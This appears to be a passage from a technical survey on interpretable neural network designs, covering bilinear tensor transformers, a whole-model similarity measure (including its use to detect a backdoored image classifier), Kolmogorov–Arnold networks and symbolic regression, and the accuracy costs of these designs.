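The weights in the bilinear version can be negative and don't add up to one, so they are no longer shares of attention. But the weight for each word depends only on that word and the current one, whereas with a softmax, raising one word's score lowers the shares of all the others. Logan Riggs, an independent researcher who has trained several tensor transformers, found that bilinear attention spreads more widely over the text than softmax attention. This wider spread may make it harder to say what a head detects.

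A head's output also includes a linear map of the earlier position's vector as a factor, so bilinear attention has degree 5. Following it with a bilinear MLP gives a block of degree 10, and six blocks have degree up to a million. Transformers also add each layer's input to its output, but the sum is still a polynomial.

Normalisation is more of a problem. Most transformers repeatedly divide each vector by its own size, and a polynomial can't contain a division by something that depends on the input. One solution, which Dooms and colleagues used in the χ-net, is to divide by a single average size instead. After training, this average is a fixed number that they could merge into the neighbouring weights, so the network is exactly polynomial.

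*When Are Two Networks the Same?*, whose senior authors are Riggs and Thomas Dooms, describes another solution for a small language model. The model normalises only once, just before it predicts the next word, by dividing the vectors at all positions by a number calculated from the first vector. Because no position receives information from later ones, this number depends only on the first word. For a given first word, the model's scores are therefore polynomial up to a constant factor, which doesn't change their order.

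Riggs keeps RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, in his larger models and considers it compatible with a tensor network. RMSNorm multiplies a whole vector by one number, so the vector's direction doesn't change. In a bilinear layer without biases, halving the input divides every pairwise contribution by four, so each pair still accounts for the same share of the output. But the shares can change when the model adds that output to the unscaled vector from before the layer, so a reader still needs to know the scale. Riggs's models also normalise the vectors q and k. He acknowledges that this step falls outside the tensor network, and he treats exactness as a matter of degree.

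### Measuring the similarity of two whole models

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* measures the cosine similarity between two entire models, treating each as one enormous table of weights. The measure doesn't require a list of terms. It is 1 if the tables are the same up to a positive factor, and −1 if they are opposite.

For a single layer, the measure also has a simple meaning in terms of outputs. Take one layer that computes x₁x₂ and another that computes x₁x₂ + x₁². Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent random numbers from the standard bell curve. On average, the product of the two outputs is 1, the square of the first output is 1 and the square of the second is 4. The similarity is

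1 / √(1 × 4) = 0.5

The method calculates these averages exactly from the weights, without sampling. Unlike a direct comparison of the weight matrices, it ignores differences that don't affect the function, such as the order of the neurons or which factor's weights are in W and which are in V.

For a stack, the algorithm starts with the inputs and goes up one layer at a time. At each layer, it computes how much every hidden dimension of one model overlaps with every hidden dimension of the other from the overlaps in the layer below. It can therefore handle a six-layer stack, which has 10⁸⁶ possible terms, without building the full table.

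However, the shortcut can give a low similarity to networks that compute the same function. Suppose one network computes x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another computes x₁x₂ and then squares it. Both output x₁²x₂², but their first layers don't overlap, since squares appear on the diagonal of the interaction matrix and x₁x₂ appears off it. The algorithm in the paper therefore gives the two networks a similarity of 0.

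To avoid this, the algorithm would have to average over every ordering of the inputs to the whole stack, as it does within each layer. According to an appendix, that takes too much computation, so the team symmetrises each layer separately. A similarity of 1 still proves that two stacks compute the same function up to a positive factor, but a low similarity doesn't prove that they differ. The paper's main guarantee, which works in both directions, therefore holds in practice only for single layers. One of the best arguments for bilinear layers is that the symmetric interaction matrix gives competing descriptions of the same function a common reference. This argument is weaker for deep stacks, where such a reference exists in principle but takes too much computation to obtain.

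### Detecting a change without explaining it

The measure works well in the experiments, most of which used one-layer networks. In one experiment, the team inserted a backdoor into an SVHN classifier by putting a small black diamond in the corner of 10% of the training images and labelling those images 9. The classifier then answered 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, and still got 81% of normal test images right.

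They then compared versions of the network saved before and after the attack. The table shows how much more similar versions from the same side of the attack were than versions from opposite sides:

| What they compared | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Whole tensor | 0.24 |
| The part of the tensor for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

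Comparing outputs works best, but only for someone who already has the diamond trigger. The tensor reveals the change without any images, and its separate parts for each digit show where to look. A user would still need an earlier version they trusted and some idea of how much similarity normally falls during harmless training. They also wouldn't learn from the result that the trigger was a diamond.

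A second experiment followed a network that learned to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. It first memorised its training examples and later suddenly began to answer new ones correctly. The similarity measure showed that its weights kept reorganising even after its accuracy was perfect.

The one test on language used a two-layer model with 2.9 million weights, fewer than 800,000 of them in its attention layers. The team saved 101 versions of the model during training. Comparing outputs or weight matrices separated only the earliest versions from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several periods with sharp transitions between them. The paper doesn't identify what the model learned at each transition, and it acknowledges that the experiments are better at detecting changes than at finding the components responsible.

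It is also unclear how much these transitions relate to language. The measure gives weight to random inputs, and most random inputs don't correspond to any text. When the team trained small networks on nine kinds of artificial data, tensor similarity correlated with output similarity at above 0.9 for eight of them. The correlation was 0.61 for the ninth, where one input was always −10, which left many of the weights with no influence on the answer. Real text leaves far more of the input space unused. Sensitivity to unusual inputs helps someone looking for backdoors, but it could make irrelevant changes look important to someone studying how a model handles English. The general formula allows other weightings, including ones based on real data, but these would make the measure depend on a dataset.

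### How much of a deep model can anyone read?

The χ-net researchers announced on their website, CompInterp (2025), that they were extending their methods to convolutional networks and transformers. The similarity measure is one result that applies to transformers. Some of the same researchers also developed the bilinear autoencoders described in the previous section. Neither the similarity measure nor the autoencoders explain how a deep tensor transformer performs a task.

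*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* suggests choosing the shortest description of a network that is accurate enough. Polynomials suit this approach because their length can be counted from their coefficients without any data. Under this rule, x₁²x₂² would be described as the square of x₁x₂ rather than the product of two separate squares, since that needs one hidden quantity instead of two. The rule only compares descriptions that someone has already found, and the shortest one could still use quantities that mean nothing to people.

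Truncation doesn't guarantee a short description either, because each remaining hidden dimension can still interact with all the others. In the street-number classifier, the interaction matrices of the middle layers were sparse, but the last layer, which did most of the nonlinear computation, was much denser. The algorithm also requires its directions to be perpendicular, so superposition is a problem for it, as it is for eigenvectors in a single layer.

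In 2026, Riggs said that he could not yet interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million weights. He was working on one language task and a few toy algorithmic tasks, and found even these very hard despite the design's mathematical advantages. Riggs is one of the main advocates of tensor transformers and has trained models several times that size, so neither hostility nor a lack of suitable models explains his assessment. He guessed that only four or five people were working on the problem full time, which may partly explain the slow progress.

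He still thinks tensor transformers are the right place to start. He thinks a researcher who can't explain how a bilinear network does a task is fundamentally confused, but at least about an object that is easy to analyse. He also thinks the approach could be worthwhile even if it doesn't work for the largest models, since people might use smaller, thoroughly understood networks for single tasks where reliability matters, such as running an electricity grid. He doesn't yet present tensor transformers as a safer alternative to ordinary ones, because he thinks researchers should first show that they can interpret a model of GPT-2's size.

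## Do KAN edge functions show what the network has learned?

Deep bilinear networks are still very hard to read, even though every interaction in them has an exact weight. KANs appear to have a better record. Liu and colleagues published readable networks for simple formulas, a problem about knots and a problem in solid-state physics, but in nearly all of these cases they already knew the answer, chose some of the curves by hand, or both. Other researchers have since tested how well the method works with less help, and have tried KANs on particle collisions and language, where there may be no short formula.

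### Formulas with known answers

For their toy examples, Liu and colleagues chose formulas that a small KAN can represent, trained a larger network than necessary, pruned it and compared the result with the formula. For x₁/x₂ with positive inputs, pruning left two logarithms and an exponential, which compute exp(log x₁ − log x₂). For the distance √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), a [4, 3, 3, 1] network shrank to [4, 2, 1, 1], with one layer each for the differences, the squares and the square root. Another network was trained to output the first decimal digit of a number between 0 and 1. It learned a separate spike for each digit, so 0.314 falls on the spike for 3.

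These are successes because training and pruning found the structure on their own, but the formulas suit the design. Liu and colleagues also fitted 15 special functions from mathematics and physics for which they knew no such formula. For one Bessel function, a [2, 2, 1] network with six curves had an error of about 0.000025. They thought it would be interesting to work out what such compact networks mean mathematically, but did not do so. A network can therefore be accurate and small enough to plot on one page without anyone yet understanding what it means mathematically.

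### Knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however someone bends or stretches the loop. A team at DeepMind had trained an MLP to predict one invariant, the signature, from 17 others. They measured which inputs affected the predictions most, and mathematicians used the results to conjecture and then prove a new theorem.

Liu and colleagues trained a [17, 1, 14] KAN on the same task. The 17 invariants feed a single hidden node, which feeds 14 outputs, one for each possible value of the signature, so the network has only 31 curves. It was right 81.6% of the time with about 200 parameters, while DeepMind's MLP was right 78.0% of the time with about 300,000. This difference in size is weaker evidence for KANs than it seems, because soon after the paper appeared, a group at Georgia Tech found that an MLP with just 60 parameters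 reaches 80%. Liu and colleagues mention this result, which the group had not published.

Most of the 17 input curves were faint in the plot. The strongest was for the real part of an invariant called the meridional translation (μᵣ). The curves for its imaginary part (μᵢ) and for the longitudinal translation (λ) were weaker. DeepMind's team had picked out the same three inputs but had found μᵢ more important than μᵣ. To check, Liu and colleagues trained KANs on single inputs, and accuracy was 65.0% with μᵣ alone and 43.8% with μᵢ alone. This supports their reading with evidence that doesn't depend on the plot.

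Getting a formula out of the network was harder. The mathematicians had found that the signature closely follows a quantity they called the slope, λμᵣ/(μᵣ² + μᵢ²). Liu and colleagues trained several KANs on the three important inputs and converted them to formulas:

| Source of the formula | Accuracy | Agreement with the slope (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians (the slope itself) | 83.1% | 1 |
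| [3, 1] KAN | 62.6% | 0.897 |
| [3, 1, 1] KAN | 71.9% | 0.934 |
| [3, 2, 1] KAN | 84.0% | 0.997 |
| [3, 2, 1] KAN, assuming a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% | 0.997 |
| Two [3, 1] KANs, one divided by the other | 77.8% | 0.977 |

The fourth row is the most instructive. This network had learned almost exactly the slope, but the formula from its curves is a nest of exponentials with a sine, a tangent and an arctangent inside. Nobody would recognise a simple fraction in it. Something close to the fraction appeared only after Liu and colleagues assumed that the answer was one polynomial divided by another:

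4.76λμᵣ/(3.09μᵢ + 6.05μᵣ² + 3.54μᵢ²)

That is a reasonable assumption to try, but it is much easier to think of when the target is known to be a fraction.

Liu and colleagues also searched for relations without choosing an invariant to predict. They trained KANs to distinguish real knots from fakes, which they made by shuffling each invariant's values among the knots. They fixed the last curve by hand as a narrow bell centred on zero. To recognise real knots, the network then has to learn 18 input curves whose sum is near zero for those knots, which gives the relation.

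They trained 200 networks, using 100 random seeds and two strengths of the penalty on complexity, and the networks fell into three groups. The first group showed the link between the signature, μᵣ and λ. In the second, the edge functions for three invariants were logarithms, which amounts to V = μᵣλ, where V is the cusp volume. This relation is true by definition. The third group connected two invariants that obey a known inequality. All three relations were correct, but each network showed only one. In a test with six variables and two built-in relations, one seed likewise gave the first relation and another gave the second. Someone who trained a single network would have had no sign that a relation was missing.

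### A boundary between two phases

In the physics examples, electrons move through a material whose structure is ordered but never repeats. Some electrons spread through the whole material and others stay in one place, and the task is to find the boundary between the two behaviours. In the simplest case, described earlier, the user's assumptions left the network with one curve to learn. Liu and colleagues also tried two harder cases, where the exact boundary was again already known.

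The first has the boundary αE + 2λ − 2 = 0, where E is the electron's energy and α and λ describe the material. The imaginary user, Alice, again chooses the output function herself. She then notices that nearly all the learned curves look like straight lines or parabolas, and allows the program to use only those. It returns a formula that is right for 99.0% of the cases. Dividing that formula by its coefficient on αE gives

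αE + 2.14λ − 2.59 + 0.07E² + 0.17α² + 0.03E + 0.04α = 0

Liu and colleagues suggest that Alice could get close to the true answer by crossing out the small terms and rounding the rest. This would give her the right form, but rounding to whole numbers produces αE + 2λ − 3 = 0, which has the wrong constant. The small terms were probably making up for the difference, and Alice could not have known this without already knowing the true answer.

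No version of the procedure recovered the second boundary, E + eᵖ − λ cosh p = 0, which contains a product of two functions. The extra input p controls how quickly the coupling between distant sites fades. The automatic formula was 97.1% accurate but consisted of nested sines, arctangents and an exponential. Alice then simplifies by hand, and in one version she correctly guesses that p enters through cosh, but the resulting formula is still unrecognisable and slightly less accurate. Because the network has only addition nodes, it has to produce λ cosh p by squaring a sum, and the product ends up inside a squared bracket with a coefficient of 2,572.

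This case also gives an early hint that a network's accuracy depends on how it reached its final shape. A [4, 2, 1, 1] KAN trained at that shape from the start was right only about 75% of the time. When Liu and colleagues trained a wider network and pruned it to the same shape, it reached 97.7%.

### Does the same data give the same formula?

A formula is a poor explanation if another random seed would have produced a different one. In *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) examined how easily this happens. They blame the usual method of assigning a formula to each curve, which takes the curve out of the network, fits every function on a list to it and keeps the best match.

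This can go wrong in two ways. Over a short range, several functions fit the same curve almost equally well once the program can stretch and shift them, so chance may decide which one it picks. Between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, sin x, tanh x and arctan x never differ by more than about 0.02. The program also doesn't account for how errors affect later layers. If a later layer applies exp(10s), an error of 0.1 in s multiplies the output by 2.7, while the same error would hardly matter if the later curve were flat. Once the program has chosen the wrong function for one curve, the other curves have to compensate for it.

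Their remedy is to test each name inside the network. The program takes the most important curve that is still unnamed, replaces it with the first of 25 candidate functions, trains the whole network for 100 steps and records the error on validation data. It then restores the network and tries the next candidate. When it has tried them all, it keeps the one with the lowest error and moves on to another curve.

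Sovrano and colleagues compared the two procedures on ten physics formulas from the Feynman collection. They varied one setting at a time (the network's width, the strength of the complexity penalty or the number of pruning rounds) and measured the final formula's error on new data. The table shows the median error for six of the ten formulas, using KANs with ordinary spline curves. Errors for different formulas are in different units, so they can only be compared within a row.

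| Formula | Naming curves separately | Naming curves inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Friction force | 9.49 | 0.033 |
| Kinetic energy | 69.4 | 0.64 |
| Gravitational force | 0.099 | 0.00025 |
| Relativistic mass | 0.074 | 0.0024 |
| Field of an electric dipole | 0.0026 | 0.0024 |
| Bohr magneton | 0.00022 | 0.00067 |

The in-context procedure had the lower median error for nine of the ten formulas, although two of those were almost ties. The usual procedure did surprisingly badly on the friction force, which is the product of just two inputs, even though these networks had multiplication nodes. Results also depended on the random seed. For kinetic energy, the usual procedure had an average error of 1,310 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2,210, compared with an average of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.39 for the in-context procedure.

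The comparison is not entirely fair to the usual procedure. Sovrano and colleagues switched off its optional preference for simple functions because they thought such preferences were arbitrary. The in-context procedure also gets far more training. Naming ten curves takes 25,000 trial steps, while each ordinary training stage lasts 200. The researchers acknowledge that they did not match the amount of computation, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than from better names. They also tried a version that needs less computation because it learns the names during training, but it failed completely on some formulas, perhaps because pruning removed good candidates too early. When they built the curves from Gaussian bumps instead of splines, naming them separately gave the best result on three of the ten formulas.

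A low error does not prove that the formula is right. The knot formula with the nested exponentials was more accurate than the mathematicians' fraction. Sovrano and colleagues say that the usual procedure often produced different functions and formulas after small changes, and that the in-context procedure was more consistent. They judged this by looking at the formulas, and leave a numerical measure of agreement to future work. They also used only one grid size, did not vary the noise in the data, and compared KANs only with other KANs, not with dedicated symbolic-regression programs. Their results suggest that the usual naming step is unreliable, but they don't show that the improved one finds the correct formula more often than a direct search would.

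Bagrow and Bongard (2025), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, argue that part of the problem arises earlier, in the curves themselves. They trained a KAN with a multiplication node on sin(x)/x. The natural factors to learn are sin x and 1/x, but other pairs, such as x sin x and 1/x², have the same product and so fit the data equally well. The standard KAN fitted the data accurately, but its curves did not match any short formula.

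Bagrow and Bongard measure this with symbolic fidelity, the share of active curves that a short expression, built from a fixed list of functions, can match to within a set tolerance. A curve counts as active if its variance is more than 1% of the variance of the node it feeds. For sin(x)/x, the standard KAN scored 0% and their version scored 100%. In their version, each curve starts as a mixture of named functions and a spline, and training penalises the number of terms that remain. The spline stays available in case the named functions aren't enough. They report that their networks generally had higher fidelity in other tests too, were often much smaller, and had competitive accuracy on real data.

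They point out that some of that advantage is built into the measure, because the list of functions used for scoring can overlap with the list used in training. They also note that fidelity is scored one curve at a time, so a network with a perfect score can still produce an unwieldy formula. For example, every curve in the nested knot formula has a name, but the formula is still hard to understand.

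### Are KANs at least better at formulas than ordinary networks?

In the 2025 revision of their critical assessment, Hou and colleagues conclude that KANs beat MLPs only at symbolic regression and consistently do worse in machine learning, computer vision and language. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks: Curse of Dimensionality and Structural Bias*, summarise two 2024 comparisons that broadly support this. Yu and colleagues found that MLPs with matched size and computation usually won except at representing formulas, where most of the KANs' advantage came from splines. Shukla and colleagues found that spline KANs were less accurate than MLPs on the scientific problems they tested. However, "consistently" seems too strong and "usually" more accurate, since the particle-physics study discussed below found the two about equal.

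In symbolic regression, a network can fit data from a formula very accurately without anyone being able to recover the formula from it. Liu and colleagues also found that, on average, KANs fit the Feynman formulas they tried only about as well as MLPs did. They suspected that the formulas were too smooth and simple for KANs to do better.

Ni and colleagues examined more specifically when KANs do better by training KANs and MLPs on artificial functions whose structure they could control. KANs had a strong advantage when each nonlinear part of the function depended on a single input, as in sin(x₁) + sin(x₂). The advantage could shrink sharply when a part combined several inputs, as in sin(x₁ + x₂), and for small networks the MLP often did better. KANs therefore do best when the data have the form of separate curves added together, which is also the form people find easiest to read.

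### Particle collisions: curves with a meaning of their own

*KAN We Improve on HEP Classification Tasks?* (Erdmann, Mausolf and Späh, 2025) tested KANs on a realistic problem with no known formula. The KANs had to separate two kinds of simulated collision at the Large Hadron Collider. Both kinds produce a Higgs boson, but the signal collisions also produce a single top quark, while the background collisions also produce a top quark and its antiparticle. The training data had 100,000 collisions of each kind, each with 22 measurements, such as the number of particle jets and their directions.

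Their simplest KAN has one layer. It applies one curve to each measurement, adds up the 22 results, and turns the sum into a probability with a sigmoid. After training, the curves resembled quantities that physicists already use, called log-likelihood ratios. For a measurement x, this is

log(p(x | signal) / p(x | background))

If a certain number of jets is three times as common in the signal as in the background, the log ratio is log 3, or about 1.1. If it is equally common in both, the log ratio is 0, so that measurement is no evidence either way. When the measurements are independent, the best possible classifier adds up these log ratios plus a constant, so Erdmann and colleagues expected the one-layer KAN to learn something close to them.

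Interpreting a curve as a log-likelihood ratio is a stronger reading than calling it a parabola, because it explains what the curve is for. A physicist can also check this reading by calculating the ratio from the data without using the network. The curves did not match their ratios perfectly, since many of the measurements are correlated. For instance, the curve for the direction of one jet differed from its ratio in size.

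The size of each curve also showed how much its measurement mattered. Erdmann and colleagues compared the sizes with two standard black-box measures of importance and found similar patterns. The largest curve was for the number of leptons (electrons and muons), which tends to be higher when there are two top quarks. Angles that carry no information on their own had curves close to zero.

The curves lost this meaning once the network had a hidden layer. In a network with three hidden nodes, each measurement had three curves, which clearly differed from the log-likelihood ratios and from the curves of the one-layer network. Their sizes also no longer measured importance directly, because later curves reshape the first layer's output. A network with 45 hidden nodes, the width the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem suggests for 22 inputs, had 1,035 curves. Erdmann and colleagues considered it too complex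 for a person to interpret. They thought somewhat larger KANs could still be useful as illustrations, and left open whether methods developed for other neural networks could explain the deeper ones.

The readable one-layer KAN classified 81.5% of the validation collisions correctly, about 1.5 percentage points fewer than the larger KANs. The gap looks bigger when measured by how much background gets through, which matters to physicists. With the threshold set to keep 70% of the signal, the one-layer KAN let through one background collision in 11.4 and the wide KAN let through one in 15.2, so the readable network admits about a third more background.

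### The same readability as an additive model

In statistics, a generalised additive model adds up one curve per input and applies a fixed function to the total. A neural additive model is a version that learns each curve with a small neural network, and a one-layer KAN with a fixed output function does the same with splines. Erdmann and colleagues mention neural additive models as an example of transparency by design, and their own most readable network is also an additive model.

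Additive models are readable because the function a model computes determines the shape of each curve. Suppose two additive models give the same total for every combination of inputs. If x₁ varies while every other input stays constant, both totals must change by the same amount, so the two curves for x₁ can differ only by a constant. The same is true of every other input. Two people who fit the data equally well will therefore see the same shapes, as long as the data cover the combinations of inputs well enough. Strong correlations between inputs weaken this, because the data then contain little information about the effect of one input by itself. In a KAN with a hidden layer, curves with different shapes can compute the same function, as the different ways of multiplying two numbers have already shown.

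However, an additive model can't represent interactions. Suppose two measurements are each equally likely to be 1 or −1 in both classes, but always agree in the signal and always disagree in the background. The best curve for each measurement is then flat, and the model does no better than chance. A single bilinear neuron could classify every case correctly by multiplying the two measurements. The collision data have some of this structure. The combined momentum of the two photons has almost the same distribution in both kinds of collision, but its correlations with the other measurements differ.

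Several of the original showcases are additive too, or nearly so. In the knot classifier, all 17 invariants feed into a single hidden node, so the network first computes an additive model and then converts its value into a signature. The relations Liu and colleagues found among 18 invariants are sums of curves set equal to zero. In the simplest physics example, the network had to learn one curve and add a straight line. When the answer needed more than one hidden node, as with the slope of a knot or the boundary that contains λ cosh p, the formulas became hard to recognise. This suggests that much of the evidence that KANs are readable is evidence that additive models are readable, and additive models don't need a KAN's additional layers.

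### How one hidden node can hold two concepts

A KAN's hidden nodes can be polysemantic, like ordinary neurons. Each hidden node holds a single number, the sum of the curves leading into it, and different combinations of inputs can produce the same sum.

KANs may even be especially good at fitting several concepts into one node. Imagine an image model with one input for cats (a) and another for cars (c), each either 0 or 1, and a hidden node that computes h = a + 2c. Two curves lead out of the node:

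| Cat (a) | Car (c) | Hidden node (h) | First outgoing curve | Second outgoing curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The first outgoing curve zigzags and recovers exactly whether there is a cat. The second is a step and recovers whether there is a car. The two concepts pass through the same node without interfering with each other. An ordinary neuron can only rescale the number it sends along each outgoing connection, whereas each connection of a KAN can decode the number differently.

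Kolmogorov's construction, with its addresses and stored answers, works this way. The penalties that make a KAN easier to plot could also encourage it, because they favour networks with few active connections. Bricken and colleagues argue that a neuron can reduce a network's error by responding to several things. Their argument should also apply to KANs, since their example concerns how many distinct states a unit has, not which function it uses.

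A reader could still work out what is happening in this small example, because the inputs have names and the two outgoing curves differ so much in shape that the node obviously has two uses. An ordinary neuron wouldn't provide that clue about its uses. Deep inside a larger network, though, the inputs would be unnamed sums of curves from an earlier layer.

### The curves of a language model

In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) replaced the MLPs of a six-layer transformer with spline KANs and trained it on 60,000 short exchanges with a character who is a fish. The model has only about 10 million parameters, but its KAN layers contain 884,736 curves, all of which Alves and Vicente reconstructed and measured.

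Only 0.4% of the curves were effectively inactive, and 87.8% were clearly not straight lines. The researchers took the 50 most active curves in each layer and fitted each with one of six simple functions, such as a cubic or a sigmoid. In 93.3% of cases the fit was nearly perfect, with R² above 0.99. This seems encouraging for turning the network into formulas.

But the result depended on the grid. In this model, each spline had a grid of only two intervals, so every curve was a blend of just six fixed shapes and could hardly have been complicated. Alves and Vicente trained the model again with finer grids:

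| Grid intervals | Most active curves with a nearly perfect fit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 93–97% |
| 5 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 13.3% |

The extra complexity in the curves did not make the models noticeably better at predicting text. The simple shapes came from the coarse grid, not from anything the network had learned about language. Even where the fits were good, Alves and Vicente warn against treating them as laws, since a cubic can match almost any smooth curve over a short range. For a stronger claim, they would want a proper search over formulas, as well as tests outside the fitted range.

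Alves and Vicente also looked for an equivalent in an ordinary MLP by varying one input at a time, with the other inputs' contributions set to zero, and recording how each output changed. The resulting curves were about as nonlinear as the KAN's. But the KAN's curves describe its layer exactly, because they are the actual parts of the layer, and a researcher can remove or edit them. The MLP's curves describe its layer only when the other inputs' contributions are zero. Removing the least active 20 to 25% of the KAN's curves barely affected its predictions, although the MLP tolerated a similar amount of whole-neuron pruning.

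A researcher can know each curve exactly without knowing what it represents. Each curve turns one entry of the model's activation vector into a contribution to another entry, and neither entry has a label. Alves and Vicente describe KANs as a practical way to audit the individual functions in a small language model, and they measure the shapes of those functions. Finding out what the entries represent would require the same methods used for the neurons of an MLP. If the entries mixed several concepts, the curves would still be exact, but each would show how one mixture of concepts affects another.

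## What the readable designs cost, and whether ordinary gated networks can be converted

Developers are unlikely to build models from bilinear layers or KANs unless these designs perform nearly as well as the ones already in use. Which design performs better often depends on whether researchers give both networks the same number of weights, data, amount of arithmetic or training time.

### Language models with bilinear layers

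Noam Shazeer of Google made the best-known early comparison in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). He trained transformers to fill in missing stretches of web text. He gave each kind of layer the same number of weights, which matters because a bilinear layer has three weight matrices and an ordinary MLP has two. In their workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues note that replacing ordinary MLPs with bilinear layers of the same width makes a transformer a third larger. In Shazeer's comparison, the bilinear layer did better than ordinary MLPs with ReLU or GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) and slightly worse than SwiGLU.

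In the later paper, Pearce and colleagues compared the bilinear layer with SwiGLU and with ReGLU, which uses ReLU in its gate. All three have matrices of the same shapes, so the models are the same size. Each model had six layers and about 30 million weights, and was trained on TinyStories. The table gives each model's loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct next token.

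| What the models had in common | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

With equal data, the loss gap of 0.016 means the bilinear model typically gave the correct token a probability about 1.6% lower than SwiGLU did. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes through the data to reach the bilinear model's final loss. With equal training time, the gap almost disappears because the bilinear layer skips the swish function and processes more text in the same time.

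Pearce and colleagues warn that better software could change the second result. For example, a program that computed the swish function and the multiplication in one step would speed up SwiGLU without changing what it learns. The 6% figure is therefore more dependable. The extra data is easy to supply where text is plentiful, but not for a developer who has already used all the suitable data.

Riggs tested larger models and replaced the attention as well. He trained four language models on web pages, each with about 500 million weights, to cover every combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLPs with softmax or bilinear attention. He then measured how much data each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Changing the MLPs made almost no difference. The version with both changes, a full tensor transformer, needed about 4% more data.

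That figure has several weaknesses. Bilinear attention computes two scores where softmax attention computes one, which gave the model about 10% more weights. Riggs also counted training steps instead of time, although softmax attention ran much faster because it had highly optimised code for graphics processors (GPUs). He assumed that someone could write equally good code for the bilinear version. In models the size of GPT-2 small, the tensor versions did much worse. He doesn't think this shows that they improve with size, because he had borrowed settings that other people had tuned for a small model with softmax attention. He estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better.

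The tensor version could come out ahead because of how bilinear attention handles long texts. A head's weight for an earlier position is (q · k)(q′ · k′), and this product of two dot products equals a single dot product:

(q · k)(q′ · k′) = (q ⊗ q′) · (k ⊗ k′)

Here q ⊗ q′ is the list of all products of an entry of q with an entry of q′. If q = (1, 2), k = (3, 1), q′ = (2, 0) and k′ = (1, 1), the left side is 5 × 2 = 10. On the right, the lists are (2, 0, 4, 0) and (3, 3, 1, 1), and their dot product is 6 + 4 = 10.

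The second list depends only on the earlier position, so a model can keep a running total of what the earlier positions contribute instead of comparing the current position with each of them. The work grows in proportion to the length of the text, not its square. For vectors q and k with 128 entries, a typical size, this saves arithmetic once the text is longer than 128², or about 16,000 tokens. But the running total has a fixed size however long the text is, so it can't preserve every distinction that softmax attention can make. Riggs accepts this loss of expressive power to save arithmetic.

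He doubts that anyone would use tensor transformers for the most capable models if they were, say, 50% less efficient. He also expects that training them specifically to be interpretable would reduce their abilities further. None of these comparisons includes that further reduction. Pearce and colleagues got their clearest digit pictures by adding noise and weight decay during training, and weight decay alone lowered accuracy.

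### A larger gap on images

Dooms and colleagues claim in their abstract that χ-nets, their stacks of bilinear layers, "retain equal accuracy" compared with ordinary networks. Their own measurements on photographs of house numbers show a gap at every depth:

| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network | Additional mistakes by the χ-net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 13% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 16% |
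| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 15% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 13% |

The difference is about two percentage points, and a χ-net needs four layers to match a ReLU network with two. Their appendix's phrase, "near-accuracy parity", is more accurate. They also found that ReLU networks benefited from more passes through the same images, while χ-nets sometimes did not. Training for slightly longer, the remedy that works for language models, may therefore fail when data are limited.

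In Abohwo and Mosen's tests, the bilinear network was likewise about two points behind SwiGLU on pictures of clothing. Bilinear layers may reduce performance more on small image collections than on text, but these experiments are small, and nobody seems to have tested them on images at close to the scale of Riggs's language models.

### KANs on an equal budget

KANs are at a disadvantage in matched comparisons because each of their connections needs more parameters. An MLP connection has one parameter, while a KAN connection has G + k + 3, where G is the number of grid intervals and k is the degree of the polynomial pieces. With cubic pieces on five intervals, each connection has 11 parameters, so the KAN's layers have to be about 3.3 times narrower to match the MLP's total.

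*KAN or MLP* (Runpeng Yu, Weihao Yu and Xinchao Wang, 2024) compared KANs with MLPs, matched for number of parameters and amount of arithmetic, and KANs did better only at representing formulas. The tests included eight image datasets, with MLPs 32 to 1,024 neurons wide and KANs 2 to 16 nodes wide. *Efficiency Bottlenecks of Convolutional Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Dahal, Murad and Rahimi, 2025) reports that even the largest KANs could not beat the smallest MLPs on these images.

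Yu and colleagues then gave the MLPs spline activation functions, so that each neuron had a learnable curve. These MLPs matched or beat the KANs on formulas too, but the splines helped little on the other tasks. Most of the KANs' accuracy on formulas therefore comes from using splines, not from putting one on every connection.

This doesn't settle which network is easier to read. Each curve in a KAN's first layer shows the effect of a single input. In an MLP with splines, each curve acts on a weighted sum of all the inputs, so a plot of it doesn't show the effect of any one input. A scientist might reasonably accept equal or slightly lower accuracy to get the KAN's plots.

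Ni and colleagues provide more recent figures for MNIST digits. They tried several architectures within each budget and report the best:

| Parameters, at most | ReLU network | Spline KAN |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 87.5% | 54.8% |
| 20,000 | 94.9% | 89.6% |
| 100,000 | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| 500,000 | 98.6% | 97.3% |

The number of inputs probably explains the very poor result in the first row. Each image has 784 pixels. If each curve has only four adjustable heights, connecting every pixel to one hidden node takes 3,136 parameters, which leaves too few to connect every pixel to a second node. The problems where KANs do well usually have only a few inputs.

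Ni and colleagues also replaced the correct labels with random ones, so that a network could succeed only by memorising the images. With up to 500,000 parameters, the ReLU network learned all 60,000 labels, while the KAN got 19.4% right, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. This shows that a KAN's parameters give it much less freedom to fit arbitrary data when there are many inputs, though being bad at memorising noise isn't necessarily a fault.

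### Do KANs escape the curse of dimensionality?

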